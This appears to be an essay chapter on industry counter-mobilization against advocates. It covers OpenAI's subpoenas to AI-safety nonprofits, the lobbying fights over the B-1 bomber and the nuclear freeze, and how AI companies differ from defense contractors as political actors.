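Some of the pressure on safety advocates has come through the courts. In 2025, OpenAI was in a lawsuit with Elon Musk, one of its founders, and sent subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticized it. These included Encode, a sponsor of SB 1047, and the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or testify, and a company in a lawsuit can send one to outsiders who might have evidence.

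On August 19, a man brought legal documents to the home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). Johnston's group had published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on the company's history. According to The Decoder, OpenAI wanted all of the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups.

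Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, also received a subpoena. He told The San Francisco Standard, "I was just thinking, 'Wow, they're really doing this.'" Mowshowitz quotes the interview in *OpenAI #15* and accuses OpenAI of using the law to punish supporters of SB 53, which California's Assembly was considering that August.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a different reason. He said Encode had sided with Musk early in the lawsuit, and OpenAI wanted to know about conflicts of interest or ties to its competitors. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to make it fit with other standards, The Decoder reports.

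Kwon's reason justifies some questions, since OpenAI would have had a fair interest in knowing if Musk had secretly paid for a campaign against it. But it could have learned that from financial records, and Johnston suggested that OpenAI could simply have asked whether Musk was funding him. Demanding every message to lawmakers and journalists went much further, because the messages would have shown OpenAI how its critics worked, regardless of who funded them.

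A large company's legal department answers subpoenas routinely. A group with one employee has to stop its other work to search its messages and needs a lawyer to explain which ones it can withhold. It may also lose sources, since a former OpenAI employee would hesitate to email a watchdog if the company might read the message.

The timing and the targets both fit an effort to counter safety advocates, but the lawsuit gave OpenAI a separate motive, and the public evidence does not show which mattered more. If OpenAI was trying to stop SB 53, it failed, since Newsom signed the bill six weeks after the visit to Johnston's home. Encode later lobbied Congress over the FRONTIER Act.

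## Defense contractors and the B-1 bomber, 1973 to 1981

In the 1970s, church and peace groups fought the defense contractor Rockwell International over the B-1, a bomber designed to carry nuclear weapons into the Soviet Union at treetop level. President Carter canceled the bomber in 1977, and President Reagan revived it in 1981.

### The iron triangle

In his farewell address of January 1961, President Eisenhower, a retired general, warned against the "unwarranted influence" of what he called the military-industrial complex, the combination of a large permanent military and a large arms industry. The political analyst Gordon Adams thought this description left out Congress. His book *The Politics of Defense Contracting* (1981) examined eight powerful contractors, including Rockwell, and described an "iron triangle" of contractors, the Pentagon and the congressional committees that control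 military spending.

Each side of the triangle has something the others need. A military service asks for a weapon, and a contractor develops it and lobbies for it. The committee members who approve the money often represent places with bases or arms factories, so the spending brings jobs to their voters. They may also receive campaign contributions. Contractors also hire former officials and sit on federal advisory committees.

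A general, an engineer and a senator can all profit from a bomber and also sincerely believe the country needs it. *A Crash Before Takeoff* (Summers, 1988) quotes Nick Kotz, the journalist who wrote *Wild Blue Yonder*, a history of the B-1, as calling the military-industrial complex "a community of interests, backgrounds, professions and ideologies".

Adams himself wrote a 1976 report against the B-1 for the Council on Economic Priorities, a research group, and later lobbied Congress to end production.

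### A coalition against one airplane

The Air Force chose Rockwell to develop the B-1 in 1970 as a replacement for the aging B-52. *The Pros and Cons of National Defense* (Ragan, 1979), a master's thesis by an Air Force major, dates the start of organized opposition to October 1973, when the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization, brought other peace groups together in Germantown, Ohio, to plan a national campaign.

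The B-1's opponents wanted to rebuild the coalition against the Vietnam War around opposition to a single weapon. Colonel Robert Hermann, who directed the Air Force's public information program, told Ragan that they expected to do better against one expensive program than against the whole defense budget. The opponents also put less emphasis on mass demonstrations and more on local education.

Clergy and Laity Concerned, a religious antiwar group, ran the Stop the B-1 Bomber/National Peace Conversion Campaign jointly with the Quakers until 1977, according to Tri-College Libraries' *Clergy and Laity Concerned Records*. Boston College's *Stop the B-1 Bomber National Peace Conversion Campaign, 1969-1976* explains that "conversion" meant adapting arms industries to peacetime production. The conversion goal gave the campaign something to offer workers who feared for their jobs.

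In February 1976, Senator William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat, announced a wider coalition that eventually included about 25 labor, church and environmental groups. Each group could oppose the bomber for its own reasons. Environmental Action criticized its fuel consumption, and the National Taxpayers Union criticized its price. A union of state and local government workers argued in an advertisement in the Texas Observer (1977) that the $87 million cost of one plane could help pay for day care and other public services. A campaign poster at the Oakland Museum of California warned of "windfall profits" for what Eisenhower had called the military-industrial complex.

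Labor was divided over the bomber. Oil workers and longshoremen joined the coalition against it, but the United Auto Workers, which had over 1.5 million members and represented aerospace workers, supported it.

The argument over cost was partly a misunderstanding. Proxmire pointed out that the estimate for 244 planes had risen from $9.9 billion to $21.2 billion. The Air Force replied that its estimates had to include future inflation, and that the real cost had grown only about 12% since 1970. Both figures could be accurate, but the fact that inflation had caused most of the increase did not show that the plane was worth the money.

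The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, helped the opponents on that question. In a 1976 study, it recommended a cheaper force of aircraft that would fire missiles from outside Soviet air defenses. The Air Force answered the next day that each of these aircraft would cost more than a B-1 and that Soviet defenses could shoot down the missiles.

### Rockwell and the Air Force organize

The bomber's supporters began organizing before the Germantown meeting. In August 1973, the Senate Armed Services Committee cut $100 million from the program because it was dissatisfied with how the program was managed. Kotz, in *The Chesapeake Bay goose hunt, the beautiful secretary*, describes the joint lobbying operation that followed as a direct reaction to the threat from Congress. At first, then, Rockwell and the Air Force were responding more to senators than to peace groups.

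By 1975, Air Force officers and Rockwell officials were meeting at the Pentagon to assign each member of Congress to the person most likely to win that member's vote. They called this "who's on who" and recorded the assignments in code. They assigned Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee to a lobbyist from Avco, which hoped to build the B-1's wings in Nashville under a subcontract worth up to $1 billion. Other members might hear from the president of the United States or the head of the auto workers' union.

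Kotz argues that the officers were breaking a federal law against lobbying by executive branch officials. A surviving memo, the Department of Defense's *Analysis of House Voting Records*, supports part of his account. It sorts House members into the categories "Firm, Swing, Loss" using votes from 1974, including one on the B-1. The memo does not prove illegal lobbying, since any department might want to know who supports its budget.

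Jobs were central to the lobbying. Over its whole history, the B-1 program gave contracts to 5,200 companies in 48 states, according to Kotz. This gave nearly every senator a local reason to support the plane. But a complicated aircraft needs thousands of suppliers anyway, so the number alone does not prove that Rockwell picked them for political reasons. Still, when a member of Congress asked, the company produced a state-by-state estimate of the jobs the bomber would create.

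Rockwell had also set up a program called Operation Common Sense in 1974. According to Proxmire, its purpose was to influence veterans' organizations, send speakers to citizens' groups and counter the campaign against the B-1.

Rockwell made its largest public effort in the summer of 1976. On May 20, the Senate had voted 44 to 37 to bar spending on the B-1 until February 1977, after the next presidential inauguration. Voteview's *Key Vote 94th Congress > Senate > Vote 796* records the result. Rockwell urged its 140,000 shareholders to contact Congress, warning that if opponents won a delay, they could kill the program the next year. Supervisors received information packets for every worker and instructions to provide stationery, envelopes and stamps. By the end of August, the company counted more than 80,000 letters.

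Rockwell's president, Robert Anderson, attacked the National Campaign to Stop the B-1 Bomber by name and accused it of "misleading statements, innuendoes and half-truths". Rockwell's drive counts as counter-mobilization because it followed the opponents' success in the Senate, targeted their coalition and disputed their arguments.

Congress voted to keep funding the bomber that summer. The letters may have helped, but the House had supported the B-1 by more than three to one in 1974, before Rockwell made any such appeal.

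### What the two sides spent

Neither side's total spending is public. The clearest figure for the opponents is a small one, the $2 per thousand that Clergy and Laity Concerned charged local groups for imitation banknotes printed with arguments against the B-1.

Rockwell had more to spend. It employed 120,000 people, and Proxmire listed advertisements it had placed in newspapers across the country, including 13 in the *Chicago Daily News*. Yet Jerry Syverson, who ran public relations for the B-1 at Rockwell, told Ragan that he had two assistants, two secretaries and "really no advertising budget". Another part of the company may have paid for the advertisements.

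Some of the money may have come from taxpayers. In August 1976, Proxmire asked the Pentagon to find out whether Rockwell had charged its campaign to government contracts. Auditors examined the company's expenses for the year ending in September 1975, so their report, which the government kept secret, did not cover the letter-writing drive of 1976. Taxpayers paid for a Pentagon staff of 150 that, according to Kotz, answered questions from Congress and worked to win votes for Air Force programs.

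The opponents did not win over most of the public either. In a national poll that Rockwell commissioned in August 1976, 57% favored the B-1 and 16% opposed it. Rockwell had a stake in the result, but a separate survey that December found similar support. However, only 23% of people in Rockwell's poll had recently heard or read anything about the bomber. Syverson blamed the eventual cancellation on a "vocal minority". The opponents could succeed without majority support because they needed to persuade only one presidential candidate and some members of Congress, and most voters had no strong reason to punish those politicians.

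### Why Carter canceled the bomber

As a candidate in June 1976, Jimmy Carter told the Democratic Party's platform committee that the B-1 "should not be funded". Adams recalls in Responsible Statecraft's *When Carter killed the B-1 Bomber* that opponents made sure the platform included a commitment to cancel it.

Opponents of the B-1 kept up the pressure after Carter won the 1976 election. More than 60 people signed up for a Quaker vigil near his home in Plains, Georgia, that December, and he came over to shake hands with each of them. Opponents held more than 165 demonstrations on a single day in February 1977, according to the American Friends Service Committee's *I was a Staff Member*. The memoir, by someone who helped organize the vigil, calls the vigil's effect on Carter "partial".

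On June 30, 1977, Carter announced that he would stop B-1 production and rely on cruise missiles, small unmanned aircraft that B-52s could launch from a distance. No president had ever canceled so large a weapon so close to production, according to Time's *Carter's Big Decision*. Carter's aides told Time that he had set aside his campaign promise and studied the question for months, mostly with Defense Secretary Harold Brown. The aides had an obvious reason to make the decision sound careful. But Carter had asked Congress in the meantime for money to build five of the planes, which he didn't need to do if he had already decided.

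The peace groups probably helped most by making the B-1 an issue in the presidential campaign, which made cancellation easier to defend. Carter also relied on the cruise missile, which the groups had no part in developing. Without it, he would have had a much harder time claiming that the country did not need a new bomber.

Adams's other explanation is that the Air Force cared more about its new fighters and did not lobby the White House hard for the B-1, which left the triangle with only two sides. Other evidence contradicts the claim that the service was unenthusiastic. Hermann told Ragan that the B-1 had been the Air Force's top priority, and the officers in Kotz's account had worked on little else. The Heritage Foundation's *Congress and the Manned Penetrating Bomber Debate* (1980) reports that many officers privately thought Carter was wrong but supported him in public.

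The Air Force took orders from the president, which is a simpler explanation than indifference for why Rockwell lost its most useful ally. Once Carter had decided against the B-1, Adams lobbied members outside the House chamber while uniformed Air Force lobbyists across the doorway urged them to vote the same way.

### How Congress kept the B-1 alive

Carter still needed Congress to remove the production money, and the votes were close.

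| Date | Chamber | Proposal | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | House | End the program | Failed, 94 to 309 | Kotz |
| July 18, 1977 | Senate | Cut production money after Carter's decision | Passed, 59 to 36 | Voteview |
| July 19, 1977 | Senate | Cut $200 million from further research | Failed, 27 to 71 | Voteview |
| September 8, 1977 | House | Drop new production money | Passed, 202 to 199 | Voteview |
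| December 6, 1977 | House | Take back $462 million already approved | Failed, 166 to 191 | Voteview |
| February 22, 1978 | House | Take back the same money | Passed, 234 to 182 | Voteview |

The last two votes were necessary because a 1974 law requires a president who does not want to spend approved money to ask Congress to cancel it. Carter made that request in July in his *Budget Rescissions Message to the Congress* (1977). The 202 to 199 vote concerned money for the following year, although Adams remembers it as the vote that granted Carter's request.

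Most of the reversal between December and February probably came from higher attendance rather than changes of opinion. Fifty-nine more members voted in February, and Carter's side gained 68 votes while the other side lost only nine.

The vote to fund research mattered more in the long run. Congress provided over $400 million to continue development, according to Adams. A senator could support the president on production and still tell voters that the country was keeping its options open. Rockwell lost its production contract but kept a working design that a later president could order.

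### Reagan's revival

By 1980, worsening relations with the Soviet Union had given supporters of a new bomber a stronger case. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, cited the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and argued that the B-52, which was slow and easy to detect by radar, would struggle against improving air defenses. Before Reagan took office, Congress ordered the Pentagon to develop a new bomber and have it ready by 1987.

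*Bomber Options for Replacing B-52s* (Mitchell 1981), a report for Congress's research service, explains why that deadline favored Rockwell. The main alternative, a "stealth" bomber designed to be hard for radar to detect, could not realistically be ready in time. On October 2, 1981, Reagan chose a modified B-1 that reportedly kept 85% of the original design, and he planned to buy 100.

Supporters argued that production would recover some of the value of the $5 billion to $6 billion the government had already spent on research for the original plane. Money already spent is a poor reason to build a weapon, but the existing design did reduce the time and technical risk. The Air Force estimated that the new program would cost $20.5 billion in 1981 dollars. The Congressional Budget Office estimated almost $40 billion, including inflation.

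Congress could have blocked the plan by voting against it in both chambers by November 18, but it did not. Most of the opposition Mitchell describes came from people who wanted to build the stealth bomber instead. The Air Force had already chosen another contractor, Northrop, for that plane. Some critics still opposed any new bomber, but the main argument was now about which one to buy. Many peace activists had turned to the campaign for a freeze on nuclear weapons.

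Rockwell and its allies had kept the B-1 program alive long enough to benefit from a change of president, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan also helped revive it. Reagan had made the bomber a symbol of his commitment to defense, and his much larger military budget let the Air Force buy it without giving up its fighters. Rockwell delivered the last plane in 1988.

### Did contributions buy votes?

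Members of Congress who receive money from defense contractors tend to support weapons programs. The money may change their votes, or contractors may give to members who already agree with them. A weapons factory in a member's district could also explain the pattern, because the member would want to protect the jobs and the company would want to keep the member in office.

Senator Baker was a Republican from a state where Avco expected to build the B-1's wings. If he voted for the bomber, his party's support for defense, jobs for his voters or a contribution could each explain it, and no one could tell from the vote alone which of these mattered.

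Political scientists try to separate these causes by comparing members of Congress with similar ideology but different amounts of contractor money or defense work in their states or districts. Studies of votes on strategic weapons by Frank Wayman in 1985, James Lindsay in 1990 and Richard Fleisher in 1993 generally found that ideology was the strongest predictor. Lindsay found that local economic benefits mattered much less. Fleisher found that contractors' contributions had a small effect on House votes after he accounted for ideology.

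Such comparisons can still overstate or understate the effect of contributions. A contractor may give to a member it knows privately favors a weapon. A general measure of ideology would miss that preference, so the comparison would attribute to the contribution a vote the member was going to cast anyway. Researchers also often measure ideology from past votes, and if earlier contributions influenced those votes, the measure would hide some of the effect of money. Floor votes also show little of the bargaining in committees, where a grateful member might help a contractor more.

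The B-1's history gives some reason to doubt that contributions decided its fate. Government contractors could not legally contribute to candidates or parties until 1976, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *The Politics of Contracting*, though their executives could give as individuals. The House backed the bomber by its widest margin in 1974, while the ban was still in force, and its support fell after the ban ended.

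Local jobs cannot explain the change either. In 1974, only 23% of the House members who voted wanted to end the program. By September 1977 the bomber was closer to production and more jobs were at stake, yet just over half voted to drop production money. In between, voters had elected two new Congresses and a president who opposed the plane.

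## Who opposed the nuclear freeze campaign, 1980 to 1984

After fighting the B-1, many peace groups made the broader demand that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop building nuclear weapons. Voters in nine states endorsed this "freeze" in 1982, and the House of Representatives did in 1983, but the two governments never agreed to one. The Reagan administration was the campaign's most active opponent. Defense contractors helped fund some of the private groups on Reagan's side, though how much they gave is mostly unknown.

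### What the freeze would have stopped

Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, persuaded peace groups to call for a nuclear freeze by both the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1979, several of these groups were already asking the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons, whether or not the Soviet Union did the same. The historian Lawrence Wittner writes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that Forsberg told them most Americans would agree if the demand applied to both countries. In April 1980, she and three peace groups published her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Each would keep the weapons it had, and cuts could follow.

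Each country also had to be able to check that the other had halted. *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement* quotes Forsberg's argument that existing national means, such as satellites, could monitor a freeze on missiles and aircraft "more easily than the complex SALT I and II agreement". SALT I and II were the arms agreements of the 1970s. A complete halt is simpler to check than a numerical limit because a single new missile would break it. But satellites cannot see inside a factory, so a halt to warhead production would have been harder to verify.

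Opponents mainly objected that a freeze would favor the Soviet Union by making its lead in land-based missiles permanent. Reagan told evangelical leaders in 1983 that a freeze at current levels would remove any Soviet incentive to negotiate seriously, as the historian Henry Maar recounts in *A Force to be Reckoned With*. Supporters replied that the two arsenals were about equal overall. Most Americans wanted a freeze but did not want to preserve a Soviet advantage, so the argument over who was ahead mattered politically.

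### From town meetings to Congress

Forsberg planned to win over peace groups first, then large national organizations and the wider public, before taking the freeze into elections. But activists in western Massachusetts put it on the ballot in November 1980 and won 59 of 62 towns. According to Maar, the freeze passed in 30 of the 33 communities in the area that Reagan carried.

The freeze movement "seemed to come out of nowhere", the sociologist David Meyer wrote in "Froze and reversed the nuclear arms race?" (Politics Outdoors, 2012), though small groups had protested against nuclear weapons since people first imagined them. Reagan's arms buildup and his officials' talk of winning a nuclear war alarmed many people who had never joined a protest. The campaign tried hard to look mainstream, and put its headquarters in St. Louis instead of an East Coast city. On June 12, 1982, nearly a million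 people rallied in New York in what was then the largest political demonstration in the country's history.

| Date | Who voted | Result for the freeze |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | Towns in western Massachusetts | Won 59 of 62 |
| March 1982 | Vermont town meetings | Won 159 of 180 |
| August 5, 1982 | U.S. House | Lost, 202 to 204 |
| September and November 1982 | Ten states | Won nine |
| May 4, 1983 | U.S. House | Passed, 278 to 149 |
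| October 31, 1983 | U.S. Senate | Lost, 40 to 58 |

More than 18 million people voted on the freeze in 1982, and 60% of them supported it, according to the University of Notre Dame (2025). Arizona was the only state to reject it. The Arizona measure would also have created an annual "Peace Sunday", according to Ballotpedia's *Arizona Proposition 201, Peace Sunday and Nuclear Weapons Freeze Initiative (1982)*.

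In 1982, the House narrowly chose a Reagan-backed alternative that called for a freeze only after both countries had reduced their arsenals. The freeze had gained 76 votes by May 1983, only partly because Democrats had won 26 more seats in November 1982. Members had also made the 1983 text easier to support by amending it so that a freeze would end if arms reductions did not follow within a set time. The resolution asked the president to negotiate and would not have cut funding for any weapon.

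### The White House campaign

In March 1982, Senators Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, announced a freeze resolution. Administration officials then planned what Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, called "a huge effort" against it. McFarlane told Wittner that he led a group with members from the CIA, the Pentagon, the State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the U.S. Information Agency, and that he sent them and their deputies around the country to speak against the freeze. This effort met every criterion for counter-mobilization, since it followed the movement's arrival in Congress, targeted its resolution and ballot measures, and answered its arguments.

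White House memos that Maar found in Reagan's presidential library describe a subtler strategy. In April 1982, the aide Red Cavaney warned that it would be "exceedingly difficult" to neutralize the movement completely. He advised against mocking its supporters, because their beliefs might have deep moral roots, and proposed working through the media and friendly think tanks. Another aide, James Cicconi, argued that the administration had to adopt "freeze language" to win over any significant part of the movement. That month, Reagan began saying that nobody could win a nuclear war, and he told protesters, "I'm with you."

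By the fall, Reagan was less conciliatory and said that "foreign agents" had helped to start the campaign. Asked for evidence, he cited two *Reader's Digest* articles and a report by the House Intelligence Committee. The committee's chairman replied that the FBI and CIA had found no evidence that the Soviets directed or manipulated the movement. The FBI's report, released in declassified form in March 1983, contained the same finding. Reagan kept insisting that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had proposed the freeze first, but President Johnson had suggested one in the 1960s, and Hatfield had offered one as an amendment to SALT II in 1979.

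Churches worried the White House more than street protests did, because Catholic voters had helped elect Reagan. When the country's Catholic bishops drafted a letter condemning the arms race, officials avoided attacking them and claimed to agree with the letter. An anonymous memo from December 1982 recommended emphasizing abortion, an issue on which the bishops agreed with Reagan. Reagan also had a powerful evangelical ally in Jerry Falwell, founder of the conservative group Moral Majority, who bought full-page newspaper advertisements against "freezeniks". But a Gallup poll found that evangelicals favored the freeze by more than three to one.

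The administration did not need a campaign fund to oppose the freeze, because taxpayers already paid the officials who gave the speeches and a president can get on the evening news for free.

### Private groups with friends in government

The American Security Council began in the 1950s by keeping files on suspected communists, with money from companies such as Sears and Motorola. In the 1970s it organized the Coalition for Peace Through Strength to lobby for larger military budgets and against the SALT treaties, according to Militarist Monitor's *American Security Council Foundation*. The coalition formed before the freeze campaign, and its members were ready to oppose the freeze when it appeared.

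The coalition had access to Congress and the White House. Letters in the Reagan Library's *American Security Council and Coalition for Peace through Strength* folder list 121 member organizations and, by February 1982, 275 members of Congress. Reagan, an early member, wrote to congratulate the council when more than half of Congress had joined. The coalition's private co-chairmen included Falwell, the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly and a vice president of McDonnell Douglas, a major military contractor.

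The coalition had less control over votes than its membership list suggested. In 1983, only 207 members of Congress voted against the freeze, 149 in the House and 58 in the Senate. Even if all of them belonged to the coalition, at least 68 of its 275 members from early 1982 must have supported the freeze, missed the vote or left Congress. A legislator could easily join a group that favored "peace through strength" and then vote for a freeze that was popular at home.

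The Committee on the Present Danger, which former officials and other prominent people had revived in 1976 to warn about Soviet power, had even better access on a small budget. Reagan had served on its executive committee, and 33 members, including Reagan, held posts in his first administration, according to Militarist Monitor's *Committee on the Present Danger* (1989). Among them were the secretary of state, the CIA director and the chief negotiator on medium-range missiles, so the committee had little need to lobby the administration. Its founding board had also included the chairman of *Reader's Digest*, but that does not prove the committee had any role in the articles Reagan cited.

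Other opponents raised money from the public. One mass mailing, held in the Reagan Library, called the freeze "more deadly" than the Panama Canal and SALT treaties combined and said Reagan needed the reader's support to stop it. Its writer, a former chief of staff of American forces in South Korea, was evidently John Singlaub, a retired general who worked for the American Security Council's foundation.

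### How much came from contractors?

Powerbase's *American Security Council, extract from The "Terrorism" Industry* describes the council as "heavily funded" by Lockheed, Boeing and General Dynamics. Spartacus Educational's *American Security Council* adds General Electric, Motorola and McDonnell Douglas. Both are critical of the council, and neither gives the amount any contractor contributed.

The council's total income is also uncertain. Spartacus Educational puts it at $2.7 million by 1984, while Powerbase reports a television budget of $5 million for 1982 alone. The larger figure may include spending by the council's foundation or the value of free airtime. Much of the money went to causes other than opposing the freeze. The council's main television program attacked the SALT treaties, and between 1983 and 1985 it ran 13 full-page newspaper advertisements supporting the MX, a new long-range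 missile.

The Committee on the Present Danger had a budget of $300,000 in 1984, from 1,100 contributors. It accepted no more than $10,000 a year from any one source, but 30 gifts of that size would have covered the whole budget, so the cap does not rule out heavy support from contractors. Its startup money came from David Packard, a founder of Hewlett-Packard and a former deputy secretary of defense. The committee's financial records survive in a collection of 595 boxes, according to the Hoover Institution's *Committee on the Present Danger records, 1976-1992*. For years, the collection's size and disorder made it hard for scholars to use, which may be one reason published accounts contain so little about contractors' share.

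Contractors' direct donations to politicians are easier to trace. In March 1983, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a program to develop defenses against nuclear missiles, which critics nicknamed "Star Wars". Political committees of companies working on SDI gave lawmakers about $6 million over roughly the next three years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SDI Firms Swell Election Coffers* (1986). Lockheed gave the most, $586,941, followed by Rockwell with $457,625.

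Little of this money can have been about the freeze, which had no chance in Congress for most of the period. Even the money's link to SDI is weak, since the senator who received the most in 1985 and early 1986 was Bob Packwood. His committee was then rewriting the tax code, which mattered to every large company.

Rockwell and its competitors had good reason to concentrate on weapons budgets rather than the freeze resolution. The B-1's supporters had already learned to count votes and jobs in budget fights. A resolution urging negotiations would not cancel any contracts, but the MX needed votes in Congress every year. In December 1982, Congress refused to release money immediately for MX production. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited the movement with this "first successful rebellion" against a major weapon, although Congress had only held up the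 money. In May 1983, three weeks after passing the freeze resolution, the House voted 239 to 186 to let MX work go ahead.

### California, and the movement's own money

Harold Willens, the chairman of a Los Angeles factory equipment company, led the effort to put a nuclear freeze measure on California's ballot. His campaign gathered more than 600,000 signatures, nearly twice as many as it needed, according to Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*. The measure, Proposition 12, required the governor to write to the president and other federal officials in support of a freeze. Robert Garrick, who had recently worked for Reagan in the White House, helped lead the committee against it. Reagan campaigned against the freeze in California that July, saying it would leave the country open to "nuclear blackmail".

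Proposition 12 won by 3,871,345 votes to 3,528,463, or 52.3% to 47.7%, according to UC Law San Francisco's *Nuclear Weapons. Initiative Statute* (1982). If about 18 million Americans voted on the freeze that year, support outside California must have averaged around 65%. The opposition may have been more effective in Reagan's home state, or voters there may have been more skeptical. Neither the ballot record nor Wittner's history gives either side's spending, so it is hard to tell whether money narrowed the margin.

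The movement had wealthy donors too. The Ford Foundation and two Rockefeller family funds spent about $7 million building up antinuclear groups between 1974 and 1982, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Give Peace a Grant*, an unsympathetic account. In 1981, a San Francisco activist started the Ploughshares Fund to coordinate donations to peace groups. Political committees such as the Council for a Livable World raised money for candidates who favored arms control.

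| Source of money | Reported amount | Problem with the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Committee on the Present Danger | $300,000 budget, 1984 | Contractors' share unknown |
| American Security Council | $2.7 million income by 1984 | Covers all its causes, and contractors' share unknown |
| Political committees of SDI contractors | About $6 million, 1983 to 1986 | Covers everything the companies wanted from Congress |
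| Three foundations that backed antinuclear groups | About $7 million, 1974 to 1982 | Includes six years before Forsberg's call |

Opponents argued that the campaign was not a real popular movement, citing its foundation money and the involvement of Washington lobbying groups. *Freeze Campaign Is Flim Flam Not Grassroots*, an article on Schlafly's website, complained that four of the organizations lobbying for the freeze had received federal tax money. In *Hiroshima hustle fleece contributors*, Steven Waldman criticized the use of freeze donations and singled out a 1985 letter from Hiroshima in which Representative Edward Markey, who wrote the House resolution, asked for money to elect members of Congress.

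These may have been fair criticisms of some of the Washington groups, but they do not explain the movement's size. The foundations' $7 million, less than $800,000 a year, could have paid for researchers and offices, but not for the volunteers who brought the freeze before 180 Vermont town meetings or the 2.3 million people who signed its petitions.

### Why the freeze failed

The president would have had to negotiate a freeze, and Reagan was unwilling to do so. Republicans also controlled the Senate. Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan won 49 states. Many of the movement's supporters evidently cared more about the economy or trusted Reagan to handle the Soviets.

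Maar adds two reasons why such a popular idea did not matter more in that election. Politicians adopted the language of the freeze to win votes and then weakened the resolution, and Reagan took over the movement's most appealing promise, safety from nuclear war, by offering SDI. The American Security Council had some part in Reagan's offer, because one of its directors, the retired general Daniel Graham, had promoted missile defense in space since 1981. But Reagan had long been interested in missile defense himself, so how much Graham influenced him is uncertain.

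Meyer emphasized American political institutions more in a 1993 article, *Institutionalizing Dissent*. He argued that Congress and established arms control groups absorbed the movement and turned its demand to stop the arms race into support for milder arms control, and that many supporters concluded the government was dealing with the problem. Press coverage fell sharply after 1983, and activists found it harder to get people to protest.

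If Meyer is right, contractors did not need to spend much to defeat the freeze. Members of Congress had their own reasons to vote for both a popular resolution and weapons that employed their constituents. The contractor spending that mattered would then be the routine spending that protected particular weapons, and adding up donations to anti-freeze groups would miss most of it.

### Whether the movement changed Reagan's policy

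Wittner argues that the campaign achieved much of its purpose without a freeze agreement. Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement that earlier presidents negotiated, yet in 1987 he signed a treaty eliminating medium-range missiles. Wittner's best evidence is a remark that ties Reagan's thinking directly to public pressure. Secretary of State George Shultz wrote in his memoirs that Reagan told him in the fall of 1983 that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons.

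Reagan may also have wanted to abolish nuclear weapons all along. The Nation's *Remembering June 12* accepts that the White House tried to co-opt the freeze but considers his wish for abolition sincere. At a 1986 summit in Iceland, he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing on abolition. Even if Reagan already wanted this, the movement could still have mattered by making it politically useful for him to pursue it.

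European protesters deserve some of the credit that Americans often give to the freeze. In November 1981, before the freeze was a major national issue, Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its new medium-range missiles if the Soviets removed theirs. According to the History News Network, an American official told a British activist that the idea came from the protesters' banners. Reagan's aides probably expected the Soviets to refuse, and at first the Soviets did. The proposal later became the basis of the 1987 treaty.

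Others give most of the credit to changes in the Soviet Union. Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and accepted terms that earlier Soviet leaders had rejected. He cannot be the reason Reagan softened his language in 1982, but the treaties came only after he took office. Wittner replies that Western peace activists influenced Gorbachev too, and Gorbachev said that his "new thinking" drew on antiwar movements. But he also had an economic reason to spend less on the arms race, so his statement does not show how much the activists changed his mind.

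The White House memos are strong evidence that the movement changed what Reagan said, and Shultz's account suggests that the movement also made him more willing to negotiate. The agreements probably depended more on Gorbachev than on the movement.

If Wittner's account is correct, a movement with modest funds could influence a president whose allies had more money and far better access. If change in the Soviet Union was decisive, the treaties are weak evidence about the power of money in American politics, because neither the foundations nor the contractors had much influence over who governed in Moscow.

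## How AI companies and defense contractors differ as political actors

Much of the political difference between defense contractors and AI companies comes from the contractors' dependence on government orders. Rockwell could not build a fleet of B-1 bombers until the government ordered one, but an AI company can train a new model without asking anyone.

### Who decides, and what the companies want

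The Pentagon is the only American customer for a nuclear bomber, and Congress has to approve the money each year. The B-1's opponents had regular chances to stop it, and production ended when President Carter and Congress refused to fund it. AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so they keep building if Congress does nothing. Safety advocates have to get a bill through committees, two chambers and a governor or president, and opponents can stop it at any stage.

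Defense contractors want a share of the defense budget, and their political giving has followed its size. Tripathi (2000), in *PAC Contributions and Defense Contracting*, found that the size of the budget explained contractors' contributions to House members from 1980 to 1994 much better than a company's own size, its dependence on military work or the contracts it won. Contractors spread their money across the defense committees when the budget grew and concentrated it on committee leaders when the budget shrank.

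AI companies mostly want freedom from rules, or at least from rules that differ between states. Leading the Future launched when New York and California were close to enacting frontier AI laws, not when a budget was at stake. But inaction does not always suit the industry, because preempting state laws requires an act of Congress. On that issue, the states and safety advocates have had the easier job of blocking a bill.

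### Jobs, local opposition and unity

The B-1 program had contractors in 48 states. In an Army War College essay, *The Role of Lobbyists in the Defense Budget and Procurement Process*, Rock (1986) suggested that jobs at home might influence Congress more than lobbyists did. His best example was the A-7 attack plane, which stayed in the budget for years although the Air Force did not want any more.

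AI companies have no equivalent to the local support that defense contractors get from their factories. A data center creates construction work but relatively few permanent jobs, and 70% of Americans oppose having one built in their area, according to a Gallup poll that the Campaign Legal Center cites. Members of Congress who defended a bomber factory were usually helping constituents who wanted it, but those who defend a data center may be siding with the company against local residents.

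Defense contractors competed for individual weapons, but they all gained from a larger military budget. There is no sign that a major contractor funded the campaign against the B-1 bomber or the one for a nuclear freeze. AI companies, however, have funded both sides of the dispute over AI safety laws. Stan reports that after the November 2026 elections, Public First, whose nonprofit arm had received $40 million from Anthropic, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

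This division helps legislators who want safety rules, because they can cite a leading developer that says it can accept them. Critics of the B-1 could sometimes cite a rival contractor, but that rival wanted to sell the Air Force a different bomber.

### Campaign money before and after 2010

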